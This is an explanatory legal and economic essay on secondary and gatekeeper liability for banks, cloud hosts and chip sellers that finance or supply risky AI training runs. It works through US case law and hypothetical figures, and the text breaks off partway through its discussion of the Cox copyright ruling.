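# Liability for lenders, cloud hosts and chip sellers who knowingly help dangerous AI development

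## What does it mean to hold a lender, host or chip seller liable for dangerous AI work?

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong or a harm. A liable person may have to pay compensation or a fine, or in the worst case go to prison. Liability normally falls on the person who did the act, but it can also fall on someone who helped, encouraged or controlled that person, which is called secondary liability. A getaway driver who never enters the shop can be liable in this way, and so can a bank that moves a fraudster's money while knowing about the fraud. Secondary liability requires an underlying wrong, meaning an unlawful act by the main actor, such as the robbery or the fraud in these examples.

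The question arises in artificial intelligence because developers rarely build powerful systems with their own resources alone. Training such a system takes enormous numbers of calculations over data, run in data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised chips. The processing power of these chips is called compute, and it is expensive. A bank, a cloud company and a chip dealer may each have made a project possible without writing any of its software. A facilitator is a firm that supplies money, hosting, chips or payments to a developer without building the AI system itself. Secondary liability would make facilitators legally responsible for a developer's wrong if they knowingly helped with it. The effect would depend on the type of firm, what it knew, and whether the developer was breaking any law at the time.

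### The suppliers behind a training run

A training run takes place on a cluster, a group of linked computers in a data centre. The developer may own the data centre, but often a cloud host owns it and rents out the machines. The owner bought the machines from a server maker or reseller, which got the chips from the firm that designed them. Lenders and shareholders finance these purchases, and payment firms process the payments. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers and manufacturers through cloud hosts and model developers to end users. Lenders and shareholders are not a separate stage in this scheme, although they fund almost every one.

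| Facilitator | What it supplies | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Specialised chips and the software to run them | Its direct buyers and their orders, often not the final user |
| Server maker or reseller | Chips built into working computers | The buyer's name, the quantity, the delivery address |
| Data centre or cloud host | Space, power, cooling and network links, or ready compute by the hour | The customer's identity, hours of use and power draw, but not code or data |
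| Lender | Borrowed money, sometimes with the chips as security | Accounts, business plan, the purpose of the loan |
| Shareholder | Capital in return for part-ownership | Anything from published accounts to board papers |
| Payment firm | Transfers of money | Payer, payee, amount and date |

The entry for hosts is based on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which covers what large and small cloud companies collect. The other entries describe ordinary practice in each trade, though a supplier with bargaining power can demand more.

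Cloud hosts already record names, billing addresses and internet addresses, the hardware each customer orders and for how many hours, and the power and network traffic of each cluster, according to Heim and colleagues. From these records a host can probably distinguish a large training run from a finished model answering its users, and estimate how much computation the run used. A customer can fake its identity details fairly easily, but it can hardly fake the hours it pays for. Because the host does not normally look at the customer's code or data, it cannot tell what material a model trained on or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. The host can shut off an account at will, but it cannot single out one dangerous model without inspecting what the customer is running.

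A host can know that somebody is training a very large model without knowing whether the model is dangerous. A lender may have read the developer's plans and the developer's account of the risks, but unlike the host, it cannot watch the machines or switch them off.

One firm can hold several of these roles. In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for a data-centre campus for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and to finance $350 billion of chips, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. That would have made Nvidia a seller, guarantor and lender. The Federal Reserve, the United States central bank, described such arrangements in a November 2026 report. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure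 a loan, and often take shares in the borrower as well. Banks may be several steps removed from any developer. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists data-centre builders, private-credit funds and utility companies among their borrowers. Published debts also don't show which companies are backing others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, estimated that seven companies had $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside host that could be held liable.

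A hypothetical start-up has $200 million of its own. It borrows $1 billion from a bank, buys chips from a reseller and rents the rest of its compute from a rich cloud host. Its project has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is therefore $500 million, which is the average loss per project if a great many start-ups took the same risk. None of this breaks a law, but the start-up's own money would not cover even the expected harm, and the full $50 billion is 250 times as large as that money.

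### Own breach and another's breach

If something goes wrong, the host might be liable for its own conduct or for helping the start-up, and these are different claims. If a statute requires hosts to identify their customers and check what they intend to do (a know-your-customer duty), a host that skips the check breaches that duty even if all its customers are harmless. The host can be liable for helping only if someone first shows that the start-up committed a wrong.

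The usual starting point in American civil law is section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a lawyers' summary of the rules on civil wrongs. The Illinois Courts quote the section in full. It has three clauses. Under clause (a), people who commit a wrong together, or to a common plan, are all liable for it. Clause (b) covers what lawyers call aiding and abetting, where the helper knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and still gives substantial assistance or encouragement. An injured person would use this clause if the bank learned that the start-up had dropped a precaution it owed to the public and then paid out the next instalment of the loan. Clause (c) applies when the helper gives substantial assistance towards a wrongful result and its own conduct, taken separately, also breaches a duty to the victim. The text of this clause does not mention knowledge, and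 a reseller that ignored checks it owed to the people at risk might fall under it.

The consequences depend on who brings the case. In a civil case, the injured person sues for damages. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the penalty may be a fine or prison. In a regulatory case, a government agency enforces rules about how a firm must run its own business, and it can act before anyone is harmed. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and that banks must keep records and help stop illicit money. In early 2024, the United States Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud hosts to check the identities of their foreign customers. One loan or sale can lead to all three kinds of case, and each has its own test for the defendant's state of mind.

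### The ladder of mental states

A company has no mind, so courts judge its knowledge and intent by those of the people who act for it. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a railroad could be guilty of a crime its employees committed within the scope of their jobs and partly for its benefit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal law and AI for practising lawyers, treats that ruling as the foundation of corporate criminal liability. A lender's or cloud host's liability can therefore depend heavily on what its loan officer or data-centre manager intended, knew or suspected.

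The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute, contains the standard definitions of mental states, ranked by culpability. The highest is purpose. A person acts purposely when he consciously tries to bring about the result. A lender that wanted the start-up's system to do damage would qualify, but such lenders must be very rare. The next is knowledge. A person knows a fact when he is aware of it, and he knowingly causes a result when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.

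Criminal law often requires that a helper intend to further the crime, not just know about it. Two American prosecutions show the difference. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx, the delivery company, allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial without giving a reason, so it settled no legal question. Just Security sensibly distinguishes the two cases on the ground that FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, whereas Backpage tailored its help to the crime. A reseller that sells chips on ordinary terms to a start-up doing dangerous AI work resembles FedEx. A host that taught a customer how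 to disguise an illegal training run would be much more like Backpage.

Wilful blindness falls just short of knowledge, and courts often accept it instead. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer that the French company SEB had made for a foreign market and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha's chief executive knew that goods for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling its copy.

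The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, but found that Pentalpha met the stricter one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the court had never held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that "willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. He added that juries may infer real knowledge from such evidence, so in many cases the two approaches probably produce the same verdict.

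The bank would be wilfully blind if its analysts strongly suspected that the start-up's chips were smuggled and asked the start-up to leave the purchase records out of the loan file, but not if they had never considered where the chips came from.

Recklessness, the next state down, means consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A host's manager who reads a credible warning about the project and does nothing may be reckless. Negligence, lower still, means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. The *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from proper conduct for both, while in an ordinary civil suit a lack of reasonable care is usually enough for negligence. Proof of a higher state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Absolute liability applies whatever the defendant's state of mind, and the code confines it to minor offences and to statutes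 whose drafters plainly intended it.

### Unlawful work and lawful work that is risky

Some of what people call dangerous AI work already breaks a law. For example, the developer may have bought chips that export rules forbid it to have, or may be training a system without a licence that a statute requires. In these cases the wrong already exists when the bank lends or the host connects the machines, so a facilitator can know about it, suspect it or avoid finding out. The law can treat these degrees of knowledge much as it does in cases about stolen goods.

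The invented start-up is one of the other projects, which are lawful but carry a risk of great harm, and these raise most of the difficulty. Its bank could read every document the start-up has, agree that the chance of disaster is 1%, and still not know in the legal sense that the project will do harm, since 1% is nowhere near practical certainty. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not supply that knowledge, because it covers existing facts that the defendant avoids confirming, not an accident that may never happen. The bank knows only of a risk, so unless it wants the harm, the most culpable mental state it can have about the harm itself is recklessness. Whether it was reckless depends on whether the risk was substantial and whether anything justified it. The *Model Penal Code* sets no percentage. One side would point to the $500 million of expected harm, the other to whatever good the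 system might do.

A lawful activity can become a legal wrong because of how someone carries it out. Just Security discusses two contrasting cases. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs, heard repeated warnings about them and saw around thirty incidents before they killed a neighbour. The state's highest court held that awareness of endangering another person's life was enough for the malice that murder requires. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company.

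Knoller and Ford owned or made the thing that caused the harm. A lender is further removed. Under clause (b) of section 876, the bank is liable only if it knows, while it is helping, that the start-up's conduct is a breach of duty. If the project is lawful but risky, nobody may be sure whether there was a breach until a court decides, years after the bank has lent the money.

Legislators can make it easier to hold a company liable by outlawing a risky practice. Heim and colleagues suggest, for example, that hosts could withhold compute for training runs above a certain size until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained approval. A host can check whether a customer has a permit, even though it cannot tell from a model's power draw whether the model is dangerous.

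## Why pursue the helper when the developer does the harm?

The obvious way to deter dangerous work is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. A developer that expects to pay in full has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to give up a project whose risks outweigh its gains. But a court cannot collect money a defendant does not have. The hypothetical start-up has $200 million and could cause $50 billion of harm, so it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what it might owe.

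Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens deterrence. A person with $30,000 treats a potential liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has. He will therefore engage in risky activities too often and with too little care. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the company can lose at most $100 million.

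Let x be the cost of the care a person takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. If the person is risk-neutral and his assets, y, are less than L, he minimises x + p(x)y instead. The smaller y is, the less care he takes, and if y is low enough he takes none.

### A precaution worth $250 million

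Suppose a $20 million programme of testing and security would halve the start-up's chance of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $500 million to $250 million, so the programme would be well worth its cost. But the start-up can lose no more than $200 million, so cutting the chance of that loss by half a percentage point is worth only $1 million to it, and it will not spend the $20 million.

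Now suppose that the lender is also liable, up to the $1 billion it lent, and that it could otherwise have recovered its loan by selling the chips. The two firms have $1.2 billion at stake, and the precaution saves them $6 million. The lender could make the precaution a condition of the loan, but the two firms would then spend $20 million to save $6 million. If the host is also liable, and rich enough to cover the rest of the $50 billion, the precaution saves the three firms $250 million, almost all of which goes to the host. The host would gain by insisting on the precaution, or even by paying for it.

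| Liable firms | Most they can lose | What the $20 million precaution saves them |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $200 million | $1 million |
| Start-up and lender | $1.2 billion | $6 million |
| Start-up, lender and rich host | $50 billion | $250 million |

A host with less money might still insist on this precaution. It costs $20 million, which is 0.5% of $4 billion, so it pays for itself once the liable firms together have $4 billion at stake. A more expensive precaution would require a larger combined stake.

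These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took due care pays nothing, so Shavell finds the problem milder. If a court would accept the $20 million programme as due care, the programme would save the start-up its whole expected bill of $2 million instead of half. The start-up and the lender together would save $12 million, which is still less than the programme costs.

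The start-up could not afford full insurance. At a fair price, it would cost as much as the expected harm, $500 million, which is more than the start-up has. All but $2 million of the premium would pay for losses that the start-up would never have borne. A law could make insurance compulsory, and the start-up would then have to weigh the whole risk before it began. Insurers able to check its precautions would charge less for a safer project. If they could not check, Shavell warns, an insured firm might take even less care than an uninsured one, which risks its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules may shut out people with little money whose projects are worth the risk.

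Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to others who have dealings with the person causing the harm. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what that person does. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied makers of products that customers use to injure other people, which is roughly a chip seller's position. They found that it is best to make customers alone liable if they can pay, but that insolvent customers under this rule take too few precautions with products that lack safety features. The economic case for pursuing a facilitator therefore depends on the developer being unable to pay. It is much weaker when the developer has hundreds of billions of dollars, at least for harms of the size in this example.

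### Which suppliers could stop a project

A rich supplier that cannot influence the project can only compensate the victims. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. A gatekeeper in this sense is a firm that can prevent a wrong by withholding its service. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such liability:

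- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could deal with.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers.

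The start-up meets the condition about penalties when they are financial, but it may not when they include prison, because its officers can be jailed even if the company has no assets. Shavell thinks the fear of prison might make people take care when the risk of losing their assets would not. That would help only where the start-up's conduct is a crime, and taking a lawful 1% risk may not be one.

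The bank has more reason of its own to worry about a disaster than the host or the reseller. If the disaster bankrupts the start-up, the bank may lose its loan, unless the chips are good enough collateral. The host would lose a customer, and the reseller, which has already been paid, would lose nothing.

The helpers differ more in control. The reseller cannot take the chips back once it has handed them over, and a buyer it refuses can try another reseller. The chip designer would be harder to avoid, since Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design according to Curl and Rozenshtein, but it often does not know who the final user is. The bank can withhold the next instalment of the loan, although other lenders and shareholders may replace it. The host can stop a training run in progress. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, most developers use machines owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google,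 so a refusal by all three would hurt. They also expect some developers to move to less regulated hosts abroad.

The host can easily detect only what its billing records show. Finding out whether a training run is dangerous takes much more work, and the customer may have to reveal training methods that it treats as trade secrets. Few of the bank's staff could judge a safety test, and the reseller learns little about how the buyer will use the chips.

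Zittrain also cites Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who use a simple test to turn people away, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A reseller can only be a bouncer, but a bank that pays out a loan over several years could be a chaperone, releasing each instalment when the start-up shows it has done the next part of its safety programme. The host can be a bouncer on any day of the contract, so it comes closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions. It could also be a chaperone if customers let it see more.

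These helpers all have a motive to monitor developers badly. Writing about law firms, investment banks and accountants in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch and may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongs. Large deals also involve several gatekeepers, which can leave gaps. The start-up's bank might assume that the host had examined the safety programme, while the host assumed that no bank would lend $1 billion without doing so.

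### Refusing customers to be safe

Liability may also make a gatekeeper too cautious. Hamdani (2002) argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* that internet companies liable for everything their users do would remove far too much lawful material. The company is penalized when a user breaks the law, but users bear most of the loss when it removes something harmless.

His example is a website of photographs, each worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes a copyright, with a penalty of 1,000 each. The site can use either of two filters, and both cost 20 per photograph. The cautious filter catches half of the infringing photographs and leaves the lawful ones alone. The aggressive filter catches 60% of the infringing photographs but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. An owner who runs the site on her own computer and pays the penalties herself prefers the cautious filter, because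 it leaves her 120 per photograph instead of 110. A hosting company on a flat fee has no share in the value of the photographs, so it chooses the aggressive filter, which lowers its filtering and penalty costs from 70 to 60 per photograph.

A cloud host may be unable to tell which customers are dangerous. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 is like the start-up and that the host is strictly liable for the harm. That customer creates an expected liability of $500 million, or $0.5 million for each of the 1,000. A host that earns $2 million per customer will serve everyone, including the dangerous one, and accept the liability. A host that earns $0.2 million per customer will serve no one, and 999 harmless customers will lose their compute. If each of them would have gained $5 million from it, the refusal destroys about $5 billion of value, which does not appear in the host's accounts, to avoid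 $500 million of expected harm.

The low-earning host might instead add $0.5 million to every bill. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) warns that such a price rise may drive out only the law-abiding clients. The start-up, with more than $1 billion to spend, would hardly notice the increase, but a university laboratory might. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) finds the same in a model of an online platform whose business users may be harmful or safe. A higher price deters the harmful users only if they value the service less than the safe ones do. Otherwise the platform has to find and block them, and liability gives it a reason to do so. But the platform does not count all of its business users' benefit, so heavy liability can make it search too hard. The best level of liability may therefore be lower than the harm those users leave uncompensated.

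### Contracts, checks and risk-based prices

Customers prefer a host that will not cut off lawful work, so competing hosts have some reason to promise restraint. Hamdani accepts that both sides would gain from such a promise, but thinks that negotiating costs, poor information and legal obstacles often prevent it. How far a host's interests match its customers' also depends on how it earns money. An auction site takes a share of each sale and loses income when it removes an item, while a university that gives its students free internet access loses no income by blocking a website. A cloud host that charges by the hour also loses income when it refuses a customer, and it has more to lose if it owns shares in the developer.

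The host could ask each customer to repay whatever the host has to pay for the customer's wrongs. The start-up's promise to do so is worth at most $200 million. A contract that requires the start-up to take the $20 million precaution, and lets the host check that it has, is worth nearly $250 million to a host that could pay for the whole harm.

Checking customers can also let the low-earning host operate profitably. If an inspection costing $0.1 million per customer always identified the dangerous one, the host would refuse that customer, serve the other 999 and keep about $0.1 million on each. But the inspection has to be very accurate. If it missed the dangerous customer one time in five, the host would still face $100 million of expected liability, which would eliminate its profit.

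The host could charge riskier customers more if it can observe something that correlates with risk, most obviously size. Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 customers train models on the start-up's scale, and that the dangerous one is among them. The host's expected liability is then $50 million for each of the ten and nothing for the other 990, whom it can go on serving at the old price. The precaution would cut that liability by an average of $25 million for each large customer that took it. If the host passed the saving on as a discount, the start-up would have a reason to spend the $20 million after all. The nine harmless developers would spend it too, without preventing any harm, but the total of $200 million is still less than the $250 million of expected harm avoided.

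If hosts are liable only for knowing help, they face much less pressure to refuse customers, because a host that cannot tell its customers apart does not know which one it is helping to do wrong. The rule can also make hosts reluctant to check what their customers are doing. Zittrain describes two court rulings from the 1990s about defamatory messages on online services. One court believed that CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded and treated it as a mere distributor, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know what it is carrying. Another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened messages to keep its service suitable for families. That court acknowledged that the company might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996, but a cloud host's lawyers could still advise it to inspect training runs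 less, as long as it stops short of wilful blindness.

Hamdani proposes that the state decide how much checking is enough, either through a regulator or through courts applying a negligence standard. A host that met the standard would not be liable if a dangerous customer got past its checks, so it would not need to drop its other customers. He also considers reducing the penalties, but thinks this would work only for companies that lose income with each item they remove.

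None of these arrangements creates a firm that could pay for the largest harms. Shavell noted that spoiled food or a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets. If the start-up's disaster would cost $10 trillion, a host worth $100 billion would stand to lose only 1% of that. Halving a 1% chance of disaster would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the host only $500 million. The host would still insist on the $20 million programme, but it would not pay for a $1 billion programme with the same effect, although that programme would prevent expected harm worth fifty times its cost. The objection is therefore weak for cheap precautions, strong for expensive ones, and strongest for the decision whether to run the project at all. Direct regulation, another of Shavell's remedies, can require expensive precautions before anyone is hurt, though its effect depends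 on the quality of the rules. He adds that regulation does not make a firm bear the expected harm of its activity, so a firm that follows every rule may still start a project that is not worth its risk.

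## When does knowing help make a company liable?

A victim who sues a helper in an American court must prove that somebody else committed a wrong, identify a law that makes helpers liable for it, and show that the help was culpable. Economists who want to extend liability to helpers envision a much less demanding rule, under which a lender or host pays whenever the start-up it helped does harm. Between 2023 and June 2026 the Supreme Court decided four cases about companies that had allegedly helped others do wrong, and the companies won all of them.

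### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American case on civil aiding and abetting is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch burgled houses in the Washington area at night, and he killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his home. Halberstam's estate sued Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, who had lived with him for five years, kept his books and helped him turn stolen goods into money that looked legitimate. She was not at the scene and did not know about that burglary. But the couple had made a fortune with no other means of support, so the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, inferred that she knew he was committing some kind of property crime at night. The court held her liable for the killing because violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime.

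The test has three elements, listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (2026). The person who receives the help must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The helper must be generally aware, at the time, of playing a part in something illegal or tortious. The helper must also knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. Courts consider six factors when deciding whether the assistance was substantial.

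| Factor | Hamilton | The start-up's host |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary, which pays only if someone can turn the loot into money | A training run, which needs compute |
| Amount of help | Small each time, large in total | A large share of the compute |
| Presence at the time | Absent | The run takes place in its building |
| Relation to the main actor | Partner who shared the proceeds | Supplier to a paying customer |
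| State of mind | Knew the business was criminal and wanted it to succeed | Knows the size of the run, perhaps not its dangers |
| Duration | Five years | Months |

The host's help is large and lasting, which favors liability, but courts do not simply add up the factors. The case against the host is weakest on its relationship to the wrongdoer and its state of mind, which have mattered most in the Supreme Court's recent cases.

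Hamilton was held liable for a killing she had not planned. The commentary to section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives two examples of how far such liability extends. A man who plans a safe-breaking with a burglar is also liable if the burglar burns down the house to hide the theft. A man who supplies wire cutters, so that someone can trespass to take back his own belongings, is not liable if the trespasser burns down the house. A reseller that helped the start-up dodge an export rule would argue that a later disaster resembled the second fire, because breaking the rule did not make the disaster any more likely.

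### A statute has to reach the helper

Hamilton was liable under the common law, which judges develop case by case. Most federal claims for damages rest instead on statutes, many of which mention only the main wrongdoer. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), a public authority in Colorado Springs had sold $26 million of bonds to pay for a property development. Central Bank was the bondholders' trustee, and the land securing the bonds had to be worth at least 160% of the debt. An underwriter warned the bank that land prices were falling and the valuation was out of date, and the bank's own appraiser thought the values optimistic. The bank still agreed to delay an independent review until after the second bond sale, and the authority defaulted before the review was complete.

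Bond buyers sued a bank for aiding a securities fraud, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four. The main anti-fraud section of the securities laws does not mention aiding and abetting, and the Court refused to presume that a law letting victims sue a wrongdoer also lets them sue those who helped. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, applied the rule in 2008 to donors accused of funding terrorism, writing that "statutory silence on the subject of secondary liability means there is none". In criminal law, by contrast, a general federal statute punishes anyone who aids a federal crime as if they had committed it.

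Congress has made knowing helpers liable in civil cases in some areas. In 1995 it let the Securities and Exchange Commission, though not investors, pursue people who knowingly help a securities fraud, and in 2010 it extended this to people who help recklessly. The Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016 lets American victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism, if a group on the government's list of foreign terrorist organisations committed, planned or authorised the act. Congress named *Halberstam* as the framework for these suits.

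If a federal AI safety statute did not mention helpers, the start-up's bank therefore could not be sued under it, whatever its loan officers knew. Congress could instead make helpers liable for recklessness, as it did for suits brought by the Commission.

### Sugar and morphine

Criminal courts have long had to decide when a seller is liable for a buyer's crime. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote the test that the Supreme Court still uses. Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the second buyer possess them. Hand held that a helper must want the crime to happen and act to make it succeed. Peoni had no interest in what happened to the notes once he had sold them.

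In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. The evidence showed at most that they knew what their customers were making. The Supreme Court held that this did not make them part of the distillers' conspiracy, because the government had not proved that they knew about it.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, contains Justice Kagan's summary of the evidence. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him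 special discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

The Court in *Direct Sales* attributed the different result partly to the goods sold. Anyone may buy sugar, and a large order has many innocent explanations. Morphine is dangerous and the law restricts its sale, so a seller can infer much more about the buyer from a huge order. Prosecutors therefore need less evidence to prove what a seller of restricted goods knew and intended. Advanced chips are more like sugar when sold to an American laboratory, but more like morphine when the buyer needs an export licence.

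Neither ruling settled the case of a seller who knows for certain and does not care. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) required a helper to intend the whole crime and to have learned of it early enough to walk away. The Court explicitly declined to say what would be enough to convict a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how he will use the gun. The start-up's host could be in the gun-shop owner's position if it learned of a crime halfway through a training run, though it could still walk away by switching off the machines.

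### Social networks and a nightclub attack

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) involved a statute that covered helpers, the 2016 terrorism Act. A member of the terrorist group ISIS had attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, that they had done too little to stop it, and that their recommendation software had shown ISIS material to likely sympathisers.

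The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting. The relatives had to show that the companies helped with the attack itself, and they did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan it. The companies had also treated ISIS like any other user, and their software matched its videos to viewers the same way it matched other videos. The relatives' theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

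The Court described the core of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". As the D.C. Circuit explains the ruling, courts weigh knowledge and the size of the help together, so more of one can make up for less of the other, and then look at how closely the help is connected with the wrong. A weak connection calls for stronger proof of culpability. A firm can be liable for everything the wrongdoer does if its help is so pervasive that the two are almost partners. The Court also left room for claims against a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or that sells something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group would be enough to make the supplier liable.

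*Atchley* is an example of help given in an unusual way. Victims of Jaysh al-Mahdi, an Iraqi militia, sued drug and medical-equipment suppliers that did business with Iraq's health ministry while the militia controlled it. According to the complaint, the suppliers paid cash bribes, typically 20% of a contract's value, and added free goods off the books, which the militia could sell on the black market. The complaint also says their agents signed contracts in a building full of armed fighters and "Death to America" slogans. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit, which had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, allowed the claims to proceed. It did not require the victims to trace a particular bribe to a particular weapon, because money is interchangeable, and it found that the payments matched the attacks in time and place.

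The same ruling helps most suppliers by requiring that a defendant know its help will be used for further attacks or will make them materially more likely. Knowing that the help goes to a terrorist organisation is not enough. Later in 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on this limit when it rejected claims against cryptocurrency platforms over the Hamas attacks of October 7. A start-up's banker who knew only that the company was reckless would have much the same defence.

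Courts still disagree about what mental state makes a helper liable. Mentzer (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts, including the Supreme Court, for citing similar precedents to support meaningfully different tests. The D.C. Circuit read *Taamneh* as requiring knowledge but not specific intent to help terrorists. Two months later, in the Cox case, Justice Sotomayor read the same ruling as requiring intent to make the wrongful act succeed, although she allowed that near-certain knowledge could prove that intent.

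### Gun makers and distant dealers

Chip designers have the most to learn from *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), because gun makers also sell through middlemen. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico argued that the makers had broken such laws by aiding dealers' illegal sales. An appeals court accepted the argument, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

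Justice Kagan had little doubt that some gun dealers sold to traffickers and that the gun makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified a single illegal sale that a particular maker had helped. She wrote that to be liable for aiding a whole category of crimes, a defendant's help must be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable." The makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and they offered law-abiding and crooked dealers the same terms. Mexico did not name the crooked dealers or give good reason to think that the makers knew who they were. Perhaps the makers could have done more to find out and cut them off, but Kagan treated that failure as an omission, which rarely counts as aiding unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

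Mexico also argued that the makers produced military-style rifles, and guns with Spanish names, that cartels particularly wanted. That argument also failed, because many lawful customers wanted the same guns. A chip designer could say the same about a processor that works equally well for a weather model and for a dangerous AI system. Its position would be weaker if it sold directly to a developer whose illegal project it knew about.

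### 163,148 notices

The music companies that sued Cox Communications could show that Cox had much more specific knowledge. Cox sells internet connections to about six million American subscribers. The companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal music downloads to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and could cut a subscriber off after 13 notices. According to the music companies, it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

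The jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each. An appeals court upheld liability for contributory infringement, copyright's version of helping, on the ground that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough. In March 2026 the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reversed that decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in just two ways:

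- The provider induced the infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music.
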